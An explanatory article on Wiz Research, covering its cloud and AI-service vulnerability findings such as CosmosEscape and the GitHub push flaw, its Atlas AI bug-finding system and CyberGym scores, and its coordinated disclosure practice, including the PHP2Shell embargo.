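# Wiz Research and its disclosure of cloud and AI vulnerabilities

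## Who works at Wiz Research, and how do they find flaws in cloud services?

Wiz Research is the security research team at Wiz, which sells software to protect what organisations keep in the cloud, on computers rented from providers such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Assaf Rappaport, Yinon Costica, Roy Reznik and Ami Luttwak founded Wiz in January 2020. Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz in March 2026. Wiz is now part of Google Cloud, which competes with several of the providers whose services the team examines.

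The team is best known for finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its design that let someone do what the system should forbid. Its researchers report them privately to whoever can fix them, then publish an account. Much of their early work was on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They have since found flaws in services from Oracle, IBM, SAP and Amazon, and in open-source programs that a good part of the internet runs on.

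### The team

Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, heads the research team. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Ami Luttwak*, an undated biography from an industry body, he led a development team in the Israeli Intelligence Corps and was later chief technology officer of Adallom, a cloud security firm that Microsoft bought in 2015. He then held the same post in Microsoft's Cloud Security Group, so he had worked on Azure's security before his team at Wiz began looking for flaws in it. Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report from August, still lists him as Wiz's chief technology officer.

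In December 2025, Wiz's *Research* page listed 45 people, grouped by the kind of work they do: 23 in threat research, seven in vulnerability research, two in AI research, and most of the others in incident response (helping customers during and after an attack), detection or general cloud security. The seven vulnerability researchers made most of the discoveries the team is best known for. Wiz's *Speakers* page lists Alon Schindel as vice president for AI and threat research.

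Threat researchers study attacks that are already under way. Wiz describes their job as investigating new vulnerabilities, exploits and trends, and then writing detections, the rules Wiz's product uses to recognise an attack on a customer. In October 2026, for example, a run of companies that host tools for AI developers announced that intruders had got into their systems. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine such companies by 30 October and added three more in the first days of November. They found no single flaw behind the breaches, but the intruders had a common target, stored passwords and keys, especially keys to paid AI models. One of the nine, Zeabur, is shutting down because of its breach.

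Anyone could have compiled that tally from public notices, but Read and McCarthy could also see how two of the stolen keys were used. Within thirty minutes of the reported theft, someone tested both with a single request. For days after that, each key was used for only 14 to 120 requests a day, which they interpreted as a check that the keys still worked. Then someone used one of the keys to make about 800,000 requests to Amazon's AI model service over thirty hours.

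AI research is the smallest of the three groups. Wiz says on its team page that AI lets attackers work faster and gives them more to attack.

Gal Nagli, whose work is somewhat separate, leads the people who attack Wiz's own customers, with their agreement, to find weak points before criminals do. In Calcalist's *Wiz’s AI hacker hunter*, an interview from July 2026, he says that Unit 8200, Israel's elite signals intelligence unit, turned him down and he taught himself instead. He later earned more than $1 million in bug bounties, payments companies make to outsiders who report flaws in their products, and met Luttwak while running his own firm. Calcalist calls him head of offensive security, while Wiz's programme for an August 2026 conference lists him as head of threat exposure.

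### The vulnerability researchers

Nir Ohfeld and Hillai Ben-Sasson both list web applications and vulnerabilities in complex high-level systems as their specialities, according to their conference speaker pages, pretalx's *Nir Ohfeld* and pretalx's *Hillai Ben-Sasson*. Ohfeld has the longer list of credits. Wiz credits Ohfeld for work on ChaosDB, a 2021 finding in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service, and on OMIGOD, four critical flaws in a little-known program that runs on a large share of the Linux machines customers rent in Azure. More recent credits include a takeover of NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs AI models for other programs to use.

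Ben-Sasson's best-known work also concerns Microsoft. Wiz credits Ben-Sasson with finding BingBang, a wrong setting that let the researchers alter Bing's search results, and with discovering that Microsoft's AI researchers had left over 30,000 internal Teams messages reachable from the internet. Security people call the second kind of flaw an exposure, which means that someone has left data or a system open by mistake, usually through a wrong setting, though the code itself may be sound. Ben-Sasson also worked on flaws in SAP AI Core, a service SAP's customers use to build and run AI models.

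Sagi Tzadik does lower-level work. Besides web applications, Wiz lists Tzadik's skills as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs directly). Tzadik's credits include several remote code execution (RCE) flaws, which let an attacker run commands on someone else's server over a network. One was in Ollama, a popular open-source program for running AI models. Another, IngressNightmare, was in software that directs traffic into clusters of servers, and Wiz estimated that it left over 40% of cloud environments vulnerable.

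Shir Tamari's position is less clear. InfoconDB's *Shir Tamari*, an undated speaker biography, calls him Head of Research at Wiz and describes him as a specialist in vulnerability research and "practical hacking" who used to consult for security companies. But the Cloud Security Alliance calls Luttwak Head of Wiz Research, and the 2025 team page lists Tamari as one of the seven people under vulnerability research. Luttwak may lead the whole team and Tamari its vulnerability research, or one of the biographies may be out of date.

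All four were still publishing for Wiz in the second half of 2026. Ben-Sasson co-signed a July post. Tzadik, Tamari, Ohfeld and colleagues (2026) described flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, in *PHP2Shell*.

Some of the better outside evidence of the group's standing comes from Microsoft, which has had to fix many of the flaws it found. Microsoft awards points to people who report flaws in its products and ranks them every quarter. In Microsoft's *Congratulations to the Top MSRC 2021 Q3 Security Researchers!* (2021), which listed the top five percent of researchers by total points, Ohfeld came third. Ronen Shustin, another of the seven, tied for fifth, and someone listed only as "Shir", presumably Tamari, tied for eighth. Eckert (2025), in *Congratulations to the top MSRC 2025 Q3 security researchers!*, put Yuval Avrahami of Wiz second overall and first for Azure.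 Ben-Sasson's biography also mentions a place on Microsoft's list of most valuable researchers but gives no year. The points are only for reports to Microsoft, so they are little guide to the group's work on anyone else's software.

### Tenant isolation

Most of the group's Azure findings are failures of tenant isolation, the separation that keeps a cloud provider's customers, called tenants, out of each other's data. Tenants need this separation because the provider keeps its prices down by serving many of them from the same machines and software.

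An attacker who guesses a password threatens one company, but one who breaks the separation between customers can use the same technique against anyone on the service, however careful they have been with their passwords, because the flaw is in infrastructure they all share. Customers cannot fix it because the provider runs the infrastructure, and they often cannot even find out how it works. When the team examined one of Azure's database services in 2022, Wiz noted that Microsoft had not published how that service kept its customers separate, and that other providers documented this for only a limited number of their services.

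### CosmosEscape

The most serious failure of this kind that the team has made public is CosmosEscape, disclosed on 30 July 2026. It affected Cosmos DB, one of Azure's main database services. Companies use Cosmos DB to store the data behind chatbots, web applications and shopping recommendations, and Microsoft uses it for Teams, Copilot and Entra ID, the system through which business customers sign in. Wiz's post *CosmosEscape* describes how the researchers got from their own database to a key that opened every database on the service. An early version of Atlas, Wiz's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, helped them. Avrahami's name is the first of six on the post, and Wiz's conference programme lists him as presenting the work in August with Lior Maman, a software engineer at the company.

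The investigation began with an odd error message from Cosmos DB, which accepts queries in several languages. One of them, Gremlin, suits data about networks of connected things. Most open-source Gremlin software runs on Java, but the error came from .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, which suggested that Microsoft had written its own Gremlin engine.

That was interesting because Gremlin engines often turn a query into a small program and run it, whereas a database that speaks SQL, the standard query language, matches each query to a fixed set of built-in operations. The program runs inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions meant to stop it from doing anything except answer the query. Such sandboxes had a poor record, and the researchers suspected, correctly, that this one would fail too. Microsoft's restrictions did not fully account for a .NET feature that lets a running program inspect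 and use other code. By querying their own database, the researchers could read and write files on the server behind it and eventually run commands there. The published demonstration runs a command that prints the server's name.

They had landed on what Wiz calls the DB Gateway, a shared service that runs queries for many customers. The customers' databases were elsewhere, and the researchers found that the gateway connected to them as any customer's program would, using the account's primary key, which gives full power to read and change everything in the account. That raised the question of where the gateway got each customer's key.

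Credentials on the gateway's machines gave access to another key, which let the gateway retrieve the primary key of whichever account it was serving. Wiz named this key the Cosmos Master Key. Microsoft had not restricted it by account, region or query language, so it could retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account. It also worked from the public internet, so an attacker who had copied it would no longer have needed the gateway. The key gave access to regional registries in which Microsoft recorded every account and the organisation that owned it. An attacker could have looked up a particular company and then opened its databases.

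Accounts that customers had closed off from the public internet were no safer, since the gateway also enforced the closure. The researchers therefore advise providers to put at least one strong barrier around anything a customer can run, and to keep as little as possible inside it, so that a customer who breaks out of a sandbox finds no powerful credentials within reach. The Cosmos DB sandbox was weak, of a type with a known history of failing, but the damage came from what Microsoft had left within reach of anyone who broke out.

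Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025. Microsoft acknowledged the report the same day and blocked the way in two days later, but removing the master key took until July 2026. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) puts this second stage at six months, though by Wiz's dates it took more than seven. Some readers online thought that was slow. InfoQ quotes others who pointed out that the gateway had relied on the master key for every request it forwarded, so Microsoft had to rebuild how credentials were handled in a service that it depends on itself, while keeping that service running.

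Outside researchers agreed that the flaw was serious. Karl Fosaaen of the security firm NetSPI told Reuters, "It's not good," but cautioned that similar flaws turn up periodically across cloud services. Microsoft did not say how many customers the flaw could have affected. The Reuters report in Claims Journal cites an estimate of thousands of customers for the service as a whole.

Microsoft says that it reviewed its access logs extensively and saw no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests, and that no one accessed customer data. This is only partly reassuring because, as InfoQ observes, neither company has said when the vulnerable engine and the key went into service, or what period the logs covered. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review covered the service's whole life or only the last three months, for example, which would be much weaker evidence that no one else found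 the flaw first. Microsoft made these claims in statements to Wiz and to reporters, and issued no advisory of its own and no CVE, the public identifier that defenders use to track a vulnerability.

### Habits that recur

Four years earlier, the team had broken into another Azure database service in a similar way. Wiz called that case ExtraReplica and was unusually open about how the researchers picked their target. After ChaosDB, they wondered whether they had found a one-off mistake or a pattern, so they listed the features of a service where it might recur. The service should give each customer a machine inside the provider's internal network and hold data worth protecting. It should also offer some way to run code on that machine, preferably one the designers had not intended, since designers who don't expect customers to run code there are less likely to have secured the internal environment.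 Managed databases fitted this description, and the researchers chose Azure's version of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database.

The researchers started with a customer account that anyone could have opened, but it lacked the privileges to run commands on the underlying machine. Then they noticed that Microsoft had modified PostgreSQL, probably to tighten its privileges and add features, and a bug in those changes gave them the control they wanted. The custom Gremlin engine in CosmosEscape gave them the same kind of opening. Presumably far fewer people have examined a provider's private changes to a popular open-source program than have examined the program's public code.

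Providers can repeat each other's mistakes when they modify software. In 2022 the team withheld details of the PostgreSQL bug in case other companies had made similar changes, and it later reported related vulnerabilities in the PostgreSQL services of Google and others. The software that providers add to customers' machines has been as fruitful a source of flaws as the software they modify. Ohfeld and a colleague, Rotem Lipowitch, have given a talk on "cloud middleware", programs that providers install on rented machines, often without the customer's knowledge. The OMIGOD vulnerabilities were in one such program. In a 2025 talk on the machines that providers rent out for AI work, Ben-Sasson and Andres Riancho described a single vulnerability that let them into three providers.

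Once inside, the researchers examine what the machine they have reached is trusted to do. In CosmosEscape, this led them from the gateway to the master key. In ExtraReplica, they found that their database could connect to other customers' databases over the internal network, even through a firewall set to refuse every connection. They still needed a password, so they investigated why Microsoft allowed the connection. Microsoft used it for replication, which copies a database to a second server as a backup. Servers used a digital certificate to prove they were allowed to make these copies, but Microsoft's check on the certificates was too loose. It accepted a certificate the researchers had obtained for their own domain, which would have let them copy other customers' entire databases. Customers who had chosen private networking were not exposed to this flaw, though such customers had been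 exposed in CosmosEscape.

They tried it on a second database of their own, in a separate account, which showed that it worked without touching anyone else's data. They also opened a test connection to one stranger's server to read the certificate it presents to anything that connects, but by their account they went no further. CosmosEscape shows similar restraint in places. Wiz says only that an attacker could "potentially" have overwritten customers' network settings, which suggests that the researchers didn't try this.

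Microsoft fixed the certificate check within three days of the report in January 2022, paid the team $40,000, and had repaired all the vulnerable servers by late February. The researchers succeeded in both cases, but Wiz does not say how many other services they have tried to get into the same way and failed, so how often the method works is unknown.

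## Why has the team turned to AI, as a target and as a tool?

AI services are an unusually good match for what the team was looking for when it chose its Azure target in 2022. A company that hosts AI models has to run whatever its customers upload, and a model can include ordinary program code, so an attacker needs only an account to take the first step of running code on the service. In *SAPwned*, a July 2024 post, Wiz's researchers gave this as their reason for thinking AI services are especially prone to tenant isolation failures. They have since begun to use AI themselves, mostly to analyze code that would take too long to read by hand.

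### Early cases

The earliest of the team's well-known AI findings took little or no hacking. In June 2023 the researchers came across a link that Microsoft's AI team had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Microsoft meant to share training data for image recognition, but the link also gave access to 38 terabytes of private files. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, these included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, private keys and Teams messages. Azure users can restrict such links to chosen files, but the Microsoft team had not done so. Microsoft said the mistake exposed no customer data (Fortune, 2023).

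The following year the team tested several companies that run AI models as a service. It found serious flaws at Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, then at Replicate, which runs models for developers, and then in SAP AI Core. SC Media counted SAP as the third such service that had failed to keep its customers apart. The researchers started as an ordinary SAP customer, then got past the restrictions on their own workload and into SAP's internal network. SecurityWeek reports that Wiz disclosed five flaws to SAP in January and February 2024, and that SAP patched them on 15 May. The flaws gave access to customers' data, including credentials for their accounts with Amazon and Microsoft, so a break-in at SAP could have spread to systems that SAP does not run.

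Ollama, whose remote code execution flaw Wiz published in June 2024, differs because people install it on their own machines, where there are no other tenants to keep out. Part of the problem was that Ollama had no login by default, so anyone who put it on the internet without adding one left it open to strangers.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a lower cost. Its fame led Wiz's researchers to check how much of its systems an outsider could reach. Wiz says they found an open database within minutes.

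They began by listing about 30 DeepSeek web addresses that anyone could have looked up. Most led to harmless things such as the chatbot, a status page and developer documentation. Two of the company's addresses also led to a database that had no password. It ran ClickHouse, an open-source program for storing and searching large volumes of logs. Wiz says anyone who found the database would have had full control over it and might have been able to get further into DeepSeek's systems.

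The database held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January 2025. They included users' chats with the assistant in plain text, secret keys for DeepSeek's software, and details of how its internal services worked. The researchers say they did nothing more intrusive than list the database's contents, but they must have read at least some entries, since their post describes the chats and keys. They thought an attacker could also have copied passwords and files from the server itself under some settings, but they did not test this.

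The team then had to tell DeepSeek, but did not know whom to contact. The company was about a year old and reportedly had no public relations staff. According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, Wiz eventually sent the details to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. In Satter's Reuters report, *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, Luttwak gives the time as "less than an hour".

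Luttwak also thought the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it before Wiz did. The quick fix would not have protected any chats they had already copied. The oldest log entry dates from about three weeks before Wiz's post of 29 January, but it doesn't show when the database became reachable.

Wiz concluded that the immediate dangers of AI come more from basic mistakes than from the futuristic threats that get most of the attention. DeepSeek's exposed database is an example, since finding it took no knowledge of AI.

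### Base44 and LiteLLM

In July 2025 the team reported a flaw in Base44, a service that uses an AI model to write applications from plain-language descriptions. Some customers had used it to build private applications for their own staff, but Base44's sign-up system did not check whether new users had been invited, so outsiders could join. The website company Wix, which had recently bought Base44, fixed the flaw within a day. As with the Azure databases, customers could have done little about the flaw themselves.

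In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) examined LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between a company's programs and the AI models they use. Programs can reach models from more than 100 providers through it, so the company can keep its keys in one place, cap its spending and filter what goes in and out. LiteLLM is also a valuable target for attackers because a server can hold a key for every provider the company pays, every prompt and answer passes through it, and it can connect models to internal tools such as databases. By Wiz's figures, about a third of cloud environments contain it.

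Thieves who break into such a server usually use the keys to run AI models at the owner's expense. The researchers wanted to know whether an intruder could go further and take over the machine. They scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers reachable from the internet and found that 9.6%, about 295, either accepted the software's default master key or required no login.

The owners had been careless, but the software made the consequences worse. If an owner had not set up a login, LiteLLM gave every visitor an administrator's powers. Administrators can add small programs that filter prompts, and the server ran those programs with full control of the machine. An outsider could therefore have run any command on those 295 or so servers.

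LiteLLM servers with a proper login had a different flaw. LiteLLM has a separate login check for connections to outside tools, because some users sign in to those tools through another company. When a user's credentials failed this check, the software opened the session anyway and relied on the other company to reject them. An intruder's access then depended on which tools the owner had made available to everyone. A database tool, for example, would have let an intruder query the database. The team confirmed that the flaw worked on hundreds of public servers.

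LiteLLM has patched the login check, the filter programs and the administrator default. It did not change a request-forwarding feature, because this does not count as a vulnerability, but an intruder with administrator powers could still use it to steal the server's cloud credentials. Wiz has seen attackers exploit the login flaw on its decoy servers, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be in use. This is stronger evidence of danger than the team has for most of its AI findings, which only the researchers are known to have exploited.

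Most of these products were young, and companies adopted them faster than their makers secured them. Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP ran customers' code on shared machines and failed to contain it, while Ollama and LiteLLM shipped with weak defaults. Microsoft and DeepSeek left data where anyone could fetch it, a mistake companies were making long before they had AI teams. Most of the cases involve access keys, which are a large part of why AI services are worth attacking, because a stolen key lets the thief into other systems. Wiz also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection for AI systems.

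### The GitHub flaw

The researchers found LiteLLM's flaws with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which searched for places where a user's input could run as a command. LiteLLM's source code is public, so a patient person could have done the same. GitHub was harder because the programs that handle its customers' code are secret.

GitHub sells a version that companies can run on their own servers, but only as compiled programs, which people cannot easily read. Wiz's podcast episode *Hacking GitHub with a Semicolon & Claude with Sagi Tzadik* describes how Tzadik had an idea about where GitHub might be weak but left it untested for two years because checking it by hand was too tedious to be worth the time. Then he connected Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to his reverse engineering software and did months of analysis in 48 hours.

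The result was CVE-2026-3854, a flaw in how GitHub handles a push, the command programmers use to send it new code. Wiz's *Securing GitHub* explains that a push passes through several internal services written in different programming languages. One service copied text from the user into an internal message without cleaning it, and the next accepted everything in the message as genuine. A user could add settings that seemed to come from GitHub itself, bypass the sandbox, and run commands on the server. This required only permission to push to one repository (a store of code), which any user could get by creating one.

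On GitHub's public site, the commands ran on storage machines that many customers shared, so this was another failure of tenant isolation. The researchers looked at the index on two of these machines and found that each listed millions of entries belonging to other people. They say they opened none of these entries, and used their own test accounts to confirm that they could have.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, received the report on 4 March 2026. GitHub's *Securing the git push pipeline* says that staff reproduced the attack within 40 minutes and fixed the public site in under two hours, while Wiz's post says within six. GitHub believes that nobody else had used the flaw, because the attack forced the public site's servers to run code that they never run in normal operation, and every logged run of that code came from Wiz's tests. This is a firmer assurance than Microsoft gave about CosmosEscape,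 though neither company says how far back its logs go.

Companies that ran GitHub on their own servers had to install the fix themselves. It had been available for seven weeks when Wiz published on 28 April, and by Wiz's data 88% of those servers still didn't have it.

GitHub said the finding would earn one of the highest rewards in the history of its bug bounty programme. Wiz has since called the reward the biggest GitHub has ever paid, but neither company gives the amount. Wiz also calls the flaw one of the first critical ones found with AI in closed-source programs. That seems fair as long as Tzadik shares the credit, since he knew where to look and the model made the search practical.

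### Atlas

Wiz says the tool behind the GitHub finding was an early version of Atlas, which it announced in July 2026. Tzadik directed the early version himself, but Wiz built Atlas to do the whole job, from reading a program to proving that it has a flaw. Wiz's *Atlas* describes this work in four stages.

Atlas starts by building a graph of how the parts of the program call each other and pass data along. It uses the graph to record where outside data enters, which routes the data can take, and which dangerous operations it could reach. The later stages can then work from the program's structure and rely less on a model's guesses about the code.

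Several AI agents then search for flaws in parallel, each testing its own ideas about how an attacker might get in. A flaw that takes several steps to trigger is easy to miss in a single pass, so Wiz runs many independent attempts and keeps the findings that prove valid.

For each candidate, one agent then argues that an attacker could really use the flaw, another argues that no attacker could, and a third weighs the evidence and decides. Atlas also merges candidates that describe the same flaw in different words. Wiz says this stage reduces false alarms more than anything else.

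For the remaining candidates, Atlas sets up a working copy of the program and runs the input that should trigger the flaw. Wiz reports a finding only if the input does trigger it.

Wiz uses ordinary code to move the work from one stage to the next, because it had found that AI models were excellent at narrow tasks but unreliable at managing a long job from beginning to end. It also uses different models for different stages, since the model that is best at reasoning through a complicated attack is often not the best at judging which findings matter. It saves the expensive models for the hardest problems. To choose models, Wiz runs each new one through Cyber Model Arena, its set of security tests for AI models, and through an internal set that scores each stage separately.

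Changes to the system that an experienced researcher expected to help often had no effect or made the results worse, so the team now measures the effect of every change. For instance, it tests the trial stage by giving it a mixture of real flaws and known false alarms and checking the verdicts.

Wiz then ran Atlas on open-source programs that many people had already examined closely, including the core of the Linux operating system and Kubernetes, which manages programs across clusters of servers. Wiz reports finding more than 200 previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is the best evidence that Atlas works, but it is hard to assess because Wiz is withholding the details until the maintainers have fixes, and it doesn't say how many of the vulnerabilities are serious or what they cost to find. The PHP flaws that Tzadik and colleagues found with AI are easier to judge, because PHP has published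 its fix.

### What the CyberGym score means

Wiz's other evidence is Atlas's score on CyberGym, a public benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. Atlas succeeded on 90.9% of them, which put it first in July 2026. The best systems scored about 20% when the benchmark came out in June 2025, and Anthropic's Mythos model reached 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the rival security company depthfirst.

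In each task, the system gets a description of a flaw that has already been fixed, along with the code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. This is useful to a defender who has received a vague report and needs to know whether the problem is real. But someone hunting for a new flaw has no description to work from and cannot be sure there is a flaw to find. Wiz acknowledges in its announcement that reproducing a known flaw is "arguably easier" than discovering an unknown one.

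By mid-August, Atlas had fallen from first to fourth, behind the Chinese security company Sangfor (93.1%), a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Microsoft, according to 江's *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二* (2026). By the end of the month, TrendAI, another security company, led with 97%, according to Gibson's *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026). The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group took the lead on 11 September with 98.5%, according to 钛媒体's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*. By 30 October, the Chinese security company 360 led with an average of 99.4% over three runs, according to 财经网's *刷新世界纪录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026).

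These gaps may not mean much. depthfirst found that some failures came from errors in the test, such as a description that did not match the fix, or an input that triggered a different flaw from the one in the task. It thinks the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect only who has tuned their system to the test. Scores above 99% could mean that the newest systems have adapted even to the faulty tasks, or that fewer tasks were faulty than depthfirst believed.

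Fudan's team used a single inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and scored 14.5% higher with it than DeepSeek did. That supports Wiz's claim that much of the performance comes from the system around the model. But a good score on this test does not require a large company's budget. Fudan scored 91.2%, slightly more than Atlas, and spent less than 5,000 yuan (around $700) on model use for the whole test.

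The Berkeley group has since published a harder test, CyberGym-E2E, in which a system has to find the flaw, prove it and write the fix. It has 920 tasks from 139 projects. depthfirst considers it much closer to security teams' work, though it still covers only some programming languages and types of flaw. A result on that test would be better evidence of what Atlas can do than the 90.9% is.

### From research to product

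Wiz is adding Atlas to Wiz Code, the product its customers use to check their own software. Scanning everything deeply would cost too much, and the results would go out of date as the code changed, so Wiz Code will watch every change and call on Atlas only where a change looks risky. Atlas works from code, while Wiz's Red Agent probes live systems as an attacker would, to check whether a weakness can actually be exploited. A companion called Green Agent plans the repair.

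The company also offers some of this work to organisations that could not easily pay for it. In *Scan for Good*, Luttwak and Nagli (2026) report that AI and human researchers have together found hundreds of exposures at public services, nonprofits and critical infrastructure operators, and that those organisations have since fixed them.

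## How does Wiz Research disclose what it finds?

Wiz Research practises coordinated disclosure, which means it privately tells a product's maker about a flaw and publishes once a fix is ready. One well-documented case concerns NGINX, a program that receives web traffic and passes it to the right application. On 21 October 2026, Wiz reported a flaw to F5, the company behind NGINX, and included a suggested fix and proof that an outsider could run commands on the server. According to Ohfeld and Schwartz's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX* (2026), F5 sent the researchers its patch for review on 10 November. F5 released its fixes on 18 November, and Wiz published its account the same day.

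When Wiz Research publishes a vulnerability, it usually gives the flaw a name, such as ChaosDB or CosmosEscape, and explains how its researchers got in. It leaves out details when other products may have the same flaw and no patch, as it did with Azure's PostgreSQL service in 2022. But it doesn't always wait for users to install an available patch before publishing, as the GitHub case showed.

Some research teams set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish a flaw whether or not the maker has a fix. Wiz does not appear to have a public deadline for flaws in other companies' products. Wiz's *Security Disclosures* is for people who find flaws in Wiz's own website and software, and it directs their reports to Google's bug bounty programme. Wiz published the GitHub flaw 55 days after reporting it, but waited more than eight months to publish CosmosEscape. Customers therefore cannot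 know how long Wiz would wait to publish a flaw that a maker was slow to fix.

### Cloud flaws and the CVE system

The CVE system for tracking flaws works well for programs that customers install and update themselves. With a cloud service, the provider runs the software and can fix it without telling anyone, and often nobody issues a CVE. That may do little harm if the provider's fix is complete, but sometimes customers also need to act, and they may never find out that they do.

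ChaosDB, the team's main example, is a flaw the researchers found in August 2021 that let Cosmos DB users obtain the keys to other customers' databases. It came from the way Microsoft had added Jupyter Notebook, a tool for exploring data with code. Microsoft had switched the feature on automatically, so many customers had it without knowing. Microsoft could repair the feature, but anyone who had already copied a key could have kept using it until the customer replaced it. Customers had to replace the keys by hand for each database account, and some also had to change their own programs.

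Wiz (2021) complained that Microsoft first emailed only a select group of customers and did not make clear how long the flaw had existed. Customers who had not received the email had little information to help them decide whether to replace their keys.

A CVE does not always solve this. Microsoft issued CVEs for OMIGOD but did not at first say which Azure services installed the affected program, so customers could not easily find out whether they had it. The same year, the team found that some of Amazon's default permissions let customers read or change other customers' data. Amazon corrected the defaults but did not change existing customers' settings, because doing so might have broken their systems. It emailed them instructions instead, and Wiz thinks many of these emails never reached the right person or got lost among other warnings.

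In November 2021 Wiz called for a public database where cloud providers would record how serious each vulnerability was, how to detect it and what customers should do. A few months later, a coalition that Wiz had started built the Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database. It is a community project, which falls short of Wiz's proposal because the providers know most about their own flaws.

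Wiz's *Increasing transparency in cloud security* describes how the CVE system began to change in 2024. In March a US government review board recommended that cloud providers work with the CVE Program to publish their flaws quickly. The programme then changed its rules to allow CVEs for significant flaws even when customers don't need to take any action. That summer Microsoft said it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services. The programme also authorised Wiz to assign CVEs.

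Microsoft issued no CVE for CosmosEscape in 2026, which seems to conflict with its promise unless it did not classify the flaw as critical.

### Who found PHP2Shell?

The disclosure of PHP2Shell was harder to coordinate because so many people had to prepare for it in secret. PHP2Shell consists of two CVEs in PHP, which about 70% of websites use. Both involve how PHP cleans up after a request that ends in a fatal error, such as running out of memory. PHP could leave corrupted data behind and later treat it as valid, which under the right conditions let an outsider run commands on the server.

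A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem from an outside security audit, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for much of the work on the language. Someone suggested how an attacker might use the flaw, but nobody found a way that worked.

The security team drafted several fixes, each with a drawback. For example, one would have broken existing programs, and another would have required changes to many third-party add-ons. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

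The problem became urgent in August 2026. On 30 July a security firm, Calif, had begun auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's security models. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) dates the first discovery to 1 August. On 11 August Calif reported to PHP that the problem from 2024 let an outsider run commands on a server. OpenAI reported the same problem that day. On 24 August Wiz reported further ways to attack it, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September.

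Accounts differ on who discovered the PHP flaws. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that Calif discovered them and that OpenAI and Wiz later verified them. Tzadik and colleagues first say that Wiz Research "uncovered" them, then thank Calif and OpenAI further down. Calif credits the discovery to all three organizations. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Wiz discovered and reported both flaws independently.

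"Verified" therefore seems too weak a word for what Wiz did, since Calif and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's role. But Calif reported thirteen days before Wiz did, and PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem for two years. The Foundation says the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz together made the problem's full impact clear.

### Nearly 100 companies and one secret

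The PHP project publishes source code, but most people get PHP from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, or in a package built by someone else. Each distributor needed time to prepare an update with the fix. The PHP team also helped adapt the fix for old versions it no longer supports.

Wiz helped to warn companies privately about the PHP vulnerabilities. In Barnes's *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, says that OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts where the PHP team knew nobody. Cloudflare and other companies that filter web traffic prepared rules to block attacks on sites that could not patch immediately. Nearly 100 vendors eventually worked under the embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set time on 22 October.

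The two flaws stayed secret until about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when their CVE numbers began to circulate online. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) traces the leak to a post on the discussion forum Hacker News. The post gave the flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0, but the real score was 9.2. The poster has since said they did not know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

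The Foundation moved the release forward to 21 October. It did not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. Meanwhile European and British cybersecurity agencies told organisations to get ready, and some site owners went offline to be safe.

At around 20:00 UTC on 20 October, Calif published a video of its exploit working against real targets, as Constantin reports in *A structural failure* (2026). Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. The Foundation believes these copies helped others develop exploits faster, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026).

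### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard, which distributes secure builds of open-source software, had received the patch in advance like other distributors. At 07:41 UTC on 21 October it published builds containing the fix, more than six hours before the agreed time of 14:00. Attackers could study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, describes the defence that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, posted on LinkedIn. On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the flaw itself, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic instruction to look for serious vulnerabilities. It received the full details the next day. By the night of 20 October, Lorenc says, several other security companies in the group had confirmed seeing exploits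 in use.

Lorenc argued that the flaw was easy to find, that much about it was already public, and that attacks had begun. He says disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of attacks. He also says that he told the group immediately and that Chainguard made the builds available to everyone, not just its customers.

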